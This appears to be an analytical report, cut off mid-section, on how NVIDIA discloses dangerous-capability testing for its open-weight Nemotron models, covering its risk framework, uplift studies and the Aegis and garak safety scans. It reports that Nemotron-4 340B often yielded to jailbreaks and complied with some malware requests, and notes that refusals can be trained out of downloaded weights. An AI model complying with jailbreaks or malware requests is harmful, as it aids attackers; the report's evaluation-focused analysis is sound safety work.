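# Disclosure of dangerous-capability testing in Nvidia's Nemotron model releases

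## What dangerous-capability testing is and what it means to disclose it

Nemotron is a family of language models from NVIDIA, the American chip company. NVIDIA releases them as open-weight models, which means that anyone can download a model's parameters, run it and retrain it, and that NVIDIA cannot recall the copies. A release normally comes with a technical report and a model card. The technical report describes how NVIDIA built the model and how the model scored. The model card is a shorter standard document on the model's uses, data, scores and limits. It includes a safety subcard, in which NVIDIA answers fixed questions on safety and security.

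Dangerous-capability testing assesses whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, or could itself act autonomously in harmful ways, regardless of what it normally refuses to do. For its Nemotron releases from 2024 to 2026, NVIDIA reports content-safety tests and ordinary benchmarks of reasoning, coding and tool use. It does not appear to report results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive hacking or autonomy. This finding is provisional because NVIDIA spreads its account of each model over several long documents, and a result missing from one may be in another. NVIDIA could also have run such tests without publishing anything about them.

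### The Nemotron releases

A base model is one from which another model is built, and a derived model is one made by compressing, altering or further training another developer's base model. Not all Nemotron models are derived, but those in the 2025 Llama-Nemotron series are, and the series is named after its source. According to NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), the company made Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by replacing many of its internal blocks with ones that need less computation, then training the smaller model further.

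The other large releases originated at NVIDIA. The company pretrained Nemotron-4 340B on 9 trillion tokens (fragments of text), according to its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). In December 2025 NVIDIA (2025) introduced Nemotron 3 as a family of three models, with Nano available immediately and Super and Ultra to follow. The figures below for that family come from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). "Active" parameters are those the model uses to process any one token.

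| Release | Date | Parameters | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 340 billion | NVIDIA's own pretraining, 9 trillion tokens |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | April 2025 | 253 billion | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 30 billion (3 billion active) | NVIDIA's own pretraining |
| Nemotron 3 Super | April 2026 (technical report) | 120 billion (12 billion active) | NVIDIA's own pretraining, 25 trillion tokens |
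| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion (55 billion active) | NVIDIA's own pretraining, 20 trillion tokens |

NVIDIA also lists a newer small model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with 30 billion parameters. Size and token count affect legal duties as well as ability, because whether a law covers a model depends on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it.

NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 itself but also used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs or predictions of another model, called the teacher. Some of the teachers came from other developers.

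### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

Content-safety testing measures how often a model gives harmful or disallowed answers to ordinary or adversarial prompts. The tester sends a batch of prompts, a person or a classifier marks each reply safe or unsafe, and the result is a percentage. NVIDIA tested Nemotron-4 340B with tools that included Aegis (a set of test prompts with a classifier) and garak (a scanner for security weaknesses).

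A model that refuses every question about pathogens gets a perfect content-safety score on that subject, even if it knows all the answers. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can keep the refusal in place and watch for people trying to get round it. With open weights, anyone who downloads the model can train the refusal away without the developer finding out. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *The WMDP Benchmark* that filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data has a related weakness, because users may put it back by further training. An open-weight model's refusal rate therefore describes the model as shipped, but not what others can turn it into, which depends on its capabilities.

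Ordinary benchmarks measure general capability. NVIDIA's model card *nemotron-3-ultra-550b-a55b* (2026) lists scores of 87.0 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 71.9 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs. High scores like these are a reason to run dangerous-capability tests but cannot replace them, because nobody has tied the scores to a particular route to harm.

The largest developers mostly agree on which harms to test for. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveys the safety policies of its members Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each policy covers at least two of three domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour. Autonomy testing checks whether a model can carry out long tasks unaided, such as AI research or acquiring resources. Most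 of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which the developer promises extra safeguards or a halt. NVIDIA has its own list of hazards in a separate risk framework.

There is less agreement on the baseline. Some developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what comparable models already make possible. This approach appeals to companies whose models trail the leaders, since withholding a model adds little safety if an equally capable one can already be downloaded. The drawback, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep," is that many releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. Supporting a claim of low marginal risk also requires measuring what the new model can do and comparing it with models already available.

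### Kinds of test, from weakest to strongest

The cheapest kind of test is a multiple-choice exam. The standard public example is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues built for over $200,000. It originally had 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each checked by at least two experts from different organisations. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the team asked about closely related knowledge instead and removed sensitive or export-controlled material. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget, lists 3,668 questions in the version now in use (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry), so scores from different years may not be strictly comparable.

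A low WMDP score is more informative than a high one, because a model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while one that does well may still be unable to turn the facts into a working procedure. Virology shows how wide that gap can be. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, points out that it remained unclear whether a novice could do anything new in a laboratory with the model's help.

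Expert-graded tasks come somewhat closer. The model writes an answer or a plan and specialists grade it, which exposes vagueness and missing steps that a multiple-choice test hides. OpenAI took a step in this direction with o3 when it turned a multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols into open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic, an example cited in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). The results depend on how good the graders are, and a sound written plan does not show that anyone could carry it out.

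In an agent task, the model gets tools and a sealed-off computer environment, called a sandbox, where it has to finish a job such as breaking into a practice system or reproducing a piece of research. This is the natural test for cyber and autonomy risks, since the worry is about what the model itself does. Success is strong evidence that the model has the capability, but failure may only mean that the tester supplied poor tools or too little time.

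Agent results also become outdated quickly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites a 2026 measurement showing that the length of task the best agents complete half the time was doubling about every four months, a rate at which it nearly triples in six months. A test of Nemotron 3 Nano in December 2025 would have revealed very little about Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026, which has eighteen times as many parameters.

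The strongest evidence on misuse comes from human uplift studies. Uplift is how much more successful people are at a harmful task with the model than with existing tools such as web search. Researchers split participants into two groups, give one the model, and compare how well each group does. Two such studies appeared in February 2026, and their results seem at first to conflict.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt harmless tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. The participants worked in a real laboratory over 39 four-hour sessions. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference well within chance. The AI group got further on many intermediate steps. A pooled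 estimate made after the fact was that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest handicap and a sizeable gain.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested only problems that people can solve at a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, and outperformed experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison.

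The most likely explanation for the difference between the two results is that AI helps much more with analysis than with handling cells and pipettes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, interprets them the same way. I would not rely heavily on the reassuring conclusion that AI helps less with lab work, though.

Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025. The same review cites later work in which frontier models gave accurate guidance through a complete virology procedure.

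Uplift studies are slow and expensive. METR observes that in-depth studies often do not fit commercial release cycles, and developers who run one before a launch tend to run a small one. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a pre-launch version of Beam with Kimi K3, an existing model, to see which gives a novice more help in planning work on a single dangerous virus. This measures marginal risk directly, but Beam's developers state that the result is not statistically significant and may not carry over to other threats. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) covers a much larger trial, with 527 red teams (groups playing the attacker) and 67 specialists. Uplift was below the threshold overall and slightly above it for radiological weapons.

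All four kinds of test depend on elicitation, which means using tools, prompting or further training to bring out the most a model can do. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices failed to use much of the models' ability. In one of their task sets, they scored refusals as zero, so a model that refused got the same score as one that could not do the task. This is a serious problem for open-weight models because other people can train the refusals out, so a fair test has to include versions trained not to refuse.

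### A five-step scale for disclosure

OpenAI, Anthropic and some other laboratories report their safety tests in a system card, a long document released with the model. NVIDIA's technical reports and model cards serve broader purposes, so a fair comparison needs a measure that works for any format. The following scale applies to each domain separately, since a developer may report a lot about biology and nothing about autonomy.

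1. No mention: the developer publishes nothing about the risk.
2. Risk named: the developer acknowledges the risk but describes no test for it.
3. Test named: the developer states that it ran a test but gives no results. A bare score with no account of the method also stops here.
4. Results with method: a reader can see what the developer tested, how, and what came out.
5. Results against a threshold, with outside testers: the developer also sets out which result would have changed its decision, and people outside the company took part in the testing.

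Most of the detail in steps 4 and 5 comes from STREAM, a reporting checklist that McCaslin and colleagues wrote in consultation with 23 experts. It asks developers to state, among other things, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of questions and runs, how humans did on the same test, and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. The checklist covers chemical and biological benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues expect it to extend easily to cyber and AI research.

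The safeguards item matters most for Nemotron, because a developer that tests only the version with refusals switched on can publish a low score that is accurate but misleading. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the same checklist to three reports from leading developers to find where their reporting could improve, so a developer does not earn a high grade just by publishing a system card.

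The step alone doesn't prove whether a developer tested well or neglected testing. Developers may also have a good reason for saying little, because details of a weapons-related test can help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues accept this and suggest that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

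Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, which is an advantage over a closed model that outsiders can examine only on its owner's terms. NVIDIA invites users to evaluate Nemotron before they deploy it. But unless NVIDIA grants early access, outsiders can begin testing only after the release, when it is too late to withdraw the weights.

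## What Nvidia's own risk framework promises to test

NVIDIA can test a Nemotron model before release, when it can still withhold the model, while most outsiders have to wait until it is released. The company has publicly addressed how it will use this early access by joining the voluntary commitments from a summit in Seoul and by publishing its own risk framework. The framework names several tests relevant to dangerous capabilities, but NVIDIA describes only garak, a scanner for security weaknesses, as a routine step before release.

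### The Seoul commitments

NVIDIA was not among the sixteen companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that the British government added NVIDIA to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025. Nemotron-4 340B therefore came out before NVIDIA was a known signatory, and the later Nemotron releases came out after.

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories agree to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate," before and during training. They also agree to consider results from outside evaluators where appropriate.

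They agree to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how they chose those thresholds, and to monitor how close each model comes to them. They also agree not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

Each signatory was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit and then be open about how it carries out its commitments. It may withhold from the public details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but it should still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government.

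A company could meet all of these commitments without publishing any test results. The signatories did not specify whether "public transparency on the implementation" means a table of scores for each model or a page about internal procedure. The commitments are also voluntary and apply only to frontier AI, so their reach depends largely on how a company defines "frontier."

### A definition that leaves out models level with the best

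NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) defines a frontier model as a very capable general-purpose model that can perform many tasks not fixed in advance and "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence." The Seoul definition is almost the same, except that it covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

An NVIDIA model exactly as capable as the best in the world would be a frontier model under the Seoul commitments but not under NVIDIA's framework, which requires a model to exceed the best existing ones. NVIDIA's threshold also rises whenever another company releases a better model. If the leading models became able to help a novice build a weapon, a slightly less capable model might have the same ability and still not count as frontier.

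Simkin and colleagues state that NVIDIA has no frontier models under development, which is easy to believe under their definition. Nemotron 3 Ultra may also fall outside the Seoul definition if it is compared with the strongest closed models, so the omission of "match" from the framework's definition probably matters more for NVIDIA's future models than for those it has already released. NVIDIA uses the term "frontier" less cautiously in its marketing. Its press release on the Nemotron Coalition, a group of partner companies, quotes the head of the software company Cursor on the benefits of accessible "frontier models." He may not have had the framework's definition in mind, but the statement that NVIDIA has no such models under development could use an update.

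The framework doesn't entirely exempt models below the frontier. Simkin and colleagues write that NVIDIA's existing risk process "can be applied" to detect emerging capabilities in its advanced models. However, the most relevant promise, to stress-test models against "extreme but plausible scenarios," appears where they explain what frontier models need beyond the usual process. The framework doesn't make clear whether a strong model just short of the frontier gets the same stress tests.

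The current text is marked "Applicable from August 2025," but METR (2025) listed a document with the same title that March, so an earlier version probably existed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, quotes NVIDIA as promising "extreme isolation of weight storage" and "advanced insider threat programs." Neither phrase is in the August text, so NVIDIA may have cut them from an earlier version. Seoul signatories agreed to explain such changes publicly, but the August text has no list of changes.

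No newer version appears to have replaced the August text. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of company policies, listed no update date for NVIDIA's document. The August text came out after Llama-Nemotron Ultra but before all the Nemotron 3 models.

### From first screening to approval

NVIDIA's process has two stages. In the preliminary risk assessment, engineers score a product from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and level of autonomy while they are designing it. The highest score becomes the product's model-risk level, from MR1 to MR5. The table below abridges Simkin and colleagues' non-exhaustive examples for each level and adds the approval each level requires.

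| | MR1 | MR2 | MR3 | MR4 | MR5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Defence and security | (no example) |
| Capabilities | Object detection, translation | Text generation, visual reasoning | Manipulating images, discovering molecules | Many "distinct" capabilities, identifying people biometrically | Many "undefined" capabilities |
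| Autonomy | Online access to the model, with or without an interface for users | Agent that always responds the same way to the same input | Agent whose responses can vary | Agent that acts on its own while people oversee it | Agent that acts on its own and needs no approval from the user |
| Approval | Engineers record evaluation results | Engineers record evaluation results | Engineers record results and mitigations, with periodic review | Detailed assessment and a business unit leader's approval | Detailed assessment and an independent committee's approval |

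NVIDIA's example of an independent committee is its own AI ethics committee, which may be independent of the team that built the model but is not independent of NVIDIA.

The detailed risk assessment has five parts: specifying the use case, identifying hazards, analysing the risk, mitigating it, and evaluating what remains. NVIDIA fits these into a "V-model," a standard engineering scheme that pairs each design step with a test step. Engineers repeat the assessment if the product changes significantly, its operating conditions change, or a severe hazard occurs. If the new assessment raises the MR level, the next version needs the stricter approval before release.

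This process suits a product with a known use. An object detector that counts stock in a shop is low-risk, but the same kind of detector is riskier when it looks for surgical instruments, because a mistake could injure a patient. That example is the best argument Simkin and colleagues offer for using their three criteria instead of the training-compute thresholds used in laws. They concede that their simplified categories have "known challenges around reliability" but believe the criteria are a better proxy for risk.

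I find this persuasive for the object detector but much less so for Nemotron. Training compute doesn't indicate whether a model will be used in a shop or an operating theatre, and a small model in a hospital can do more damage than a large one in a game. But the people who download an open-weight model, rather than NVIDIA, decide where it is used and how much autonomy it gets. That leaves capabilities as the only criterion that depends on the model itself, and the table sorts them by description, without any measurement. Compute is a crude measure, but it is numerical, and a developer knows it before training begins.

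### Where Nemotron 3 Ultra would fall

Under NVIDIA's table, its largest model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, would be rated MR1 for use because it is a general-purpose language model with no single intended industry. But someone may download it for defence work, which would be rated MR4.

Capabilities are harder to rate. Text generation alone is MR2, but NVIDIA's benchmarks for Ultra also cover scientific reasoning and software repair, so it has a wide variety of capabilities. The model is MR4 if these are "distinct," meaning that engineers can list and test each one, or MR5 if they are "undefined," because users will find uses that nobody at NVIDIA listed.

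The weights cannot act autonomously until someone builds a system around them. An agent that works under human oversight would be MR4, and one that acts without a user's approval would be MR5. NVIDIA does intend the wider family to be used for agents. Interfaze's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B NVFP4*, a third party's copy of the details for a smaller model released in August 2026, lists "long-running autonomous agents" first among the model's best uses.

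Unless NVIDIA assumes an agent that acts without user approval, the result depends on whether Ultra counts as "undefined". That seems to me the more natural description of a general-purpose model that anyone may retrain. But Simkin and colleagues also treat MR5 as the level for frontier models, and NVIDIA says it isn't developing any, which points to MR4. The level determines who signs off, a committee for MR5 or the leader of a business unit for MR4. At either level, NVIDIA should have completed a detailed risk assessment for Ultra.

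NVIDIA can lower a model from MR5 to MR4 only by evaluating it within a well-defined set of operating conditions and then technically restricting it to those conditions. This could work for a model running on NVIDIA's servers, but not for downloadable weights, because NVIDIA cannot keep other people's copies within the conditions it tested.

### The arithmetic of a hazard score

In the detailed assessment, engineers give each hazard a score between 1 and 64, using this formula:

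risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. The other four terms are each scored 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers being worse. For example, a transient hazard gets 0.5 for duration and a permanent one gets 2. A hazard that is easy to detect gets 0.5 for detectability, and one that stays latent gets 2.

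The table's values give a score of 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1 for the mildest possible hazard and 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64 for the worst, which matches the stated range.

The formula cannot produce the score in the same document's worked sample. Simkin and colleagues give a score of 49 to disinformation that a user draws out with adversarial prompts. Each of the two brackets in the formula can only equal 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. With a frequency of 4, the brackets would have to multiply to 12.25, and no pair of those values does. With a frequency of 3 or lower, they would have to multiply to about 16.3 or more, which is above the maximum of 16. The nearest possible score is 48, and the next one up is 64.

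The 49 may be a slip for 48 or a leftover from an older scale. The sample is only a template, so the error may not have affected any real release. The sample then applies three controls (blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of use, and adding a hidden watermark), which lower the score to 5. Starting from 48, the score can reach 5 only if frequency falls from 4 to 1, so the prompt filter has to make a highly probable hazard very improbable. It might do that on a hosted service, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filter and the rate limit. Simkin and colleagues accept that downloadable models offer fewer opportunities for mitigation.

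A deeper problem is that NVIDIA's formula defines severity as duration plus speed of onset, with no term for how many people get hurt. A hazard with a very low probability and the worst possible value on every other term scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, the same as a highly probable hazard with middling values on the other terms (4 × 2 × 2 = 16). A rare attack that kills thousands could therefore score the same as a frequent nuisance. This makes the formula a poor way to assess CBRN weapons, where most of the concern is about improbable events with enormous harm.

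Leaving out the scale of harm weakens the scores most when they are used to compare types of risk. Simkin and colleagues consider comparing risk levels across models and types of risk far more useful than the exact numbers. Stelling and colleagues call the scoring "sophisticated" but find that NVIDIA does not seem to connect it to risk scenarios. NVIDIA also gives no score at which it would cancel a release.

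### Four hazards and the tests named for them

NVIDIA lists four hazards that frontier models may present:

- cyber offence, such as finding or exploiting weaknesses in computer systems
- CBRN weapons
- persuasion and manipulation, including disinformation
- discrimination at scale

This list omits autonomy, even though it is one of the three criteria that set the MR level. The framework treats autonomy as something a developer decides to give a product, and one of its suggested controls is to restrict functions such as long tasks, web browsing and setting new sub-goals. Such restrictions make sense for a finished product, but they don't measure what a model could do if someone else lifted them, which is what autonomy testing is for. This approach is also poorly suited to models that NVIDIA offers for building agents.

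The most relevant test that Simkin and colleagues name is WMDP, the multiple-choice exam on hazardous knowledge, which does not cover radiological or nuclear weapons. They also list TruthfulQA, FEVER and GLUE for false or misleading content, and BBQ and BOLD for biased language.

Nvidia's risk framework says that few public benchmarks measure frontier risks directly and suggests repurposing others. MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, would need adapting to look for malicious code. MoleculeNet, a collection of chemistry data, could become a test of whether a model can generate toxic compounds. ARC, a set of school science questions, could help detect unintended capabilities. Some of these ideas are a long way from working tests. Turning MBPP into a serious test of cyberattack ability, for example, would mean writing most of it from scratch.

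NVIDIA says it is "committed to conducting comprehensive testing" for weaknesses related to systemic risks, aiming to find them before public deployment. But it presents WMDP and the other benchmarks as available tools, without promising to run any of them on a given model. On the five-step disclosure scale, naming WMDP in a general policy does not count as naming a test for Nemotron, because NVIDIA would have to state that it ran the benchmark on that model.

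The framework is more definite about red teaming, in which human experts try to make the model produce "harmful, biased, or disallowed outputs" and probe each safeguard separately. It is more definite still about garak, which NVIDIA uses as a "highest-priority assessment of models before release." Both are useful, but they mostly look for ways to make a model misbehave, so they are content-safety tests.

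In the framework, Simkin and colleagues write that NVIDIA stores "all relevant data from the risk evaluation process" in its model cards. They suggest that an assessment with 50% confidence may be enough during development, while figures for a model card could come from one with 95% to 99% confidence.

If NVIDIA ran WMDP on a Nemotron model and considered the result relevant, the result should appear in the model card. When a card contains no such result, NVIDIA may not have run the test, may have judged the result irrelevant, or may have left it out despite the policy. Simkin and colleagues do not define "relevant", which leaves the company a lot of discretion.

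### What other companies' policies state

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies on nine elements. METR finds five of the elements in NVIDIA's framework: security for model weights, safeguards at deployment, conditions for halting development, accountability, and plans for updating the policy. METR does not list NVIDIA under the other four: capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, elicitation, and the timing of evaluations. These four determine how and when a company tests a model and what a bad result would change.

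NVIDIA is in the minority on all four. Nine of the twelve policies have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, nine set out when evaluations take place, and seven cover elicitation. The table gives examples from policies in force in 2025. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026, so its row may be out of date.

| Company | Example of a threshold | What the company does if safeguards fall short |
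|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use CBRN weapons | Withdraws the model, and pauses training of equally capable ones until security is sufficient |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat | Does not deploy; at a higher threshold, halts development |
| Meta | The model would uniquely enable a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Stops development; at a lower threshold, does not release |
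| Microsoft | The model gives someone with a general science education meaningful uplift towards a known CBRN threat | Pauses development and deployment |
| Amazon | The model lets a non-expert reliably produce and use a CBRN weapon | Does not deploy |
| NVIDIA | None | Has "mechanisms to pause development when necessary," with no condition given |

METR relies on that one phrase to count NVIDIA among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. This is generous, because Simkin and colleagues do not describe what would make a pause necessary. They mention removing a model from the market or deleting it as a last resort, but neither step would affect copies people have already downloaded.

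The other policies have weaknesses too. Stelling and colleagues complain that most companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful." xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does set a numerical limit, requiring its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. But the result depends on how often the model refuses, so it is closer to a content-safety score than to a capability threshold. Meta, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 leave out autonomy, as NVIDIA does. In METR's list, these four companies' policies cover neither automated AI research nor loss of control, while eight others cover at least one of the two.

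For open-weight models, the most serious omission is probably a plan for elicitation. OpenAI's policy calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, and for further training as part of the test if the company is going to release the weights. Anthropic's policy calls for testing models without the safety training that could hide what they can do. NVIDIA does promise to restrict the retraining of frontier models in its own software, NeMo Customizer, but people who have the weights can use other software.

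Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. NVIDIA got 16%, slightly below the median of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. NVIDIA scored above the median on governance (23% against 20%) and below it on analysing and evaluating risk (11% against 17%). It got zero for justifying its elicitation methods, for how often it evaluates models, and for having outsiders check or repeat its evaluations.

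I would treat the exact percentages with some caution. The scoring involves judgement, and the summary for NVIDIA lists a "robust risk modeling methodology" as a strength and "lacking risk modeling" as a weakness. The scores also cover only what a company puts in its framework, so NVIDIA could be testing more thoroughly than it has promised.

A company that trails the leaders can still set a clear trigger for testing. Magic, a small developer of coding models, promised that if one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it would have a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations in place before going much further. G42 first runs public benchmarks. If its model does worse on them than another developer's model that evaluators have found to be clearly below a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its model is below the threshold too. Otherwise, it tests in more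 depth. NVIDIA could adopt G42's rule for Nemotron with little effort, though it would have to run the benchmarks and name the model used for comparison.

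## Nemotron-4 340B, June 2024

NVIDIA released Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024, a few weeks after the Seoul summit and about eight months before the company joined the summit's commitments. The release consisted of a base model, an instruct model trained to answer requests in conversation, and a reward model that scores other models' answers. NVIDIA promoted the family especially as a source of synthetic data, text generated by one model to train another.

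Nvidia tested the instruct model's safety with Aegis, garak and human red teaming, and disclosed several weaknesses. But all the safety results it published concern what the model will write. None measures how much the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system, or what it could do without human help.

### What Aegis measures

Aegis is a set of labelled conversations and classifiers that mark text as safe or unsafe. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes how the set was built. Prompts came from a public Anthropic collection, and another model, Mistral, answered them. Twelve annotators then labelled the conversations, with at least three labels for each and agreement of about 74%. The test portion has 1,199 items, of which the annotators considered 639 unsafe, 412 safe and 148 ambiguous.

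NVIDIA gave the test prompts to Nemotron-4 and to Llama 3 70B, which Meta (2024) had released that April, and measured the share of replies that an Aegis classifier marked unsafe. It charts this percentage for both models but doesn't state the numbers in the text, where it calls Nemotron-4's rate "very low" and the two models "comparable" in safety.

The test has twelve risk categories, plus "Needs Caution" for ambiguous cases. The table groups them by how NVIDIA describes Nemotron-4's unsafe replies.

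| Unsafe replies, in NVIDIA's text | Categories |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Violence, suicide and self-harm, sexual content involving minors, private information, harassment, threats, Needs Caution |
| Some, which NVIDIA planned to reduce in later versions | Criminal planning, regulated substances |
| No description | Guns and illegal weapons, hate, sexual content, profanity |

The weapons category, the most relevant to dangerous capability, is one of the four that NVIDIA doesn't describe. It covers statements that could help people acquire, make or use illegal weapons, such as explosives, biological agents and chemical weapons. In the full Aegis dataset, it has 516 of about 26,000 labels, or 2%. If the test portion has the same mix, about two dozen of its items concern weapons of any kind, including guns.

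The Aegis classifier judges whether a reply is of a harmful kind, not whether it is correct, so adding more weapons prompts would not make it a capability test. In one example from Ghosh and colleagues, someone asks how to post a bomb without getting caught, and Mistral gives a rambling, muddled answer. The annotators reasonably labelled the exchange unsafe, though an expert grading the answer for practical help would probably give it a very low mark. A refusal counts as safe even if the model could have answered correctly.

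The classifier's accuracy also limits what the comparison with Llama 3 can show. Ghosh and colleagues trained two classifiers from Meta's Llama Guard, one that treats ambiguous conversations as unsafe and one that treats them as safe. On the Aegis test set, their F1 scores were 0.85 and 0.76, respectively. F1 combines how many unsafe items a classifier catches with how often its warnings are right, and a perfect score is 1. NVIDIA doesn't specify which version it used for Nemotron-4.

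That accuracy is enough to identify a model that answers half of all harmful requests, but probably not to rank two models that both rarely give unsafe replies. NVIDIA acknowledges in a footnote that the classifier produces both false positives and false negatives.

Nemotron-4 may also have done well partly because it had already learned from similar examples. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, warn that developers have widely used the same Anthropic collection of prompts, including to train models out of bad behaviour.

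### What garak found

Each garak probe sends prompts designed to cause one kind of failure, sometimes thousands of them, and a detector checks the replies with keywords or a classifier. Derczynski and colleagues list probes for:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training
- prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the model's instructions
- leaks of training data
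- false claims
- toxic language
- requests for malware

None of the listed probes is devoted to biology, chemistry or autonomous action.

NVIDIA scanned Nemotron-4 in ten categories at several stages of development and summarised the results as "nominal to good performance." However, the model gave wrong answers to impossible logic problems and denied that some prime numbers were prime. NVIDIA also describes it as susceptible to existing jailbreaks, with a "pass rate below 30%."

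NVIDIA does not define that rate. The *Calibration* page of garak's current documentation defines the pass rate as one minus the attacks' success rate. If NVIDIA used the term the same way in 2024, more than 70% of the attempted jailbreaks worked. The phrase could also mean that fewer than 30% worked, but such a low success rate would be an odd illustration of a weakness.

NVIDIA reports that the model blocked some malware requests and complied with others, both for whole programs and for parts of them. NVIDIA adds that nobody checked whether the resulting code worked. A dangerous-capability test would start with that check, but garak checks only whether the model complies. In a sample log for a different model, Derczynski and colleagues show a malware request whose detector is named "AnyCode," which suggests that a reply fails if it contains any code, working or not.

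The exact scores deserve little weight. According to garak's *FAQ*, the results do not have scientific validity, and Derczynski and colleagues call it pointless to treat them as a benchmark because each user can configure the scan differently. NVIDIA does not report how many jailbreaks it tried or which ones, so the 30% figure cannot be used to compare this model with later Nemotron models.

NVIDIA gives even less detail about the human red teaming. It says people interacted with the model and evaluated its responses, but not how many took part, what they asked or what they found. They may have asked about pathogens or hacking. NVIDIA mentions no outside testers, and its list of Nemotron-4 contributors includes Ghosh and Derczynski, who led the work on Aegis and garak.

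The jailbreak figure appears to mean that the model usually refused plain harmful requests but usually complied when users applied a few jailbreak techniques. If so, its ability to help with harmful tasks would matter a good deal, even before anyone retrained the weights.

### Eight search terms

The model card, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct*, is the other main document for this release. The table below shows where eight terms linked to dangerous-capability testing occur in the card and the technical report. It excludes words inside charts.

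| Term | Technical report | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Absent | Absent |
| Biological | Only in the definition of the Aegis weapons category | Absent |
| Chemical | Only in the same definition | Absent |
| WMDP | Absent | Absent |
| Cyber | Absent | Absent |
| Autonomy | Absent | Absent |
| Uplift | Absent | Absent |
| Red team | Human red teaming and descriptions of garak | A section heading and human red teaming |

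The surrounding text doesn't describe a dangerous-capability test in other terms either. The missing word alone wouldn't show this, because a text can cover a topic without naming it, such as by discussing malware without using the word "cyber".

In its launch post, NVIDIA wrote that the model "performed well across a wide range of risk indicators" and referred readers to the model card for more on the safety evaluation. The card names the three methods but gives no results, so readers would not learn about the jailbreaks or the malware from it. The safety subcard has only four fields: the model's applications, any life-critical uses, restrictions on use, and restrictions on the model and its data.

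The base model has even less documentation. Its subcard, in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Base*, has the same four fields, and the technical report gives its scores only for general knowledge, common sense, reasoning and code. The base model also lacks the later training that taught the instruct model to tell safe replies from unsafe ones, so anyone who wants the model's abilities without its refusals could start with the base model.

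### Practice in mid-2024

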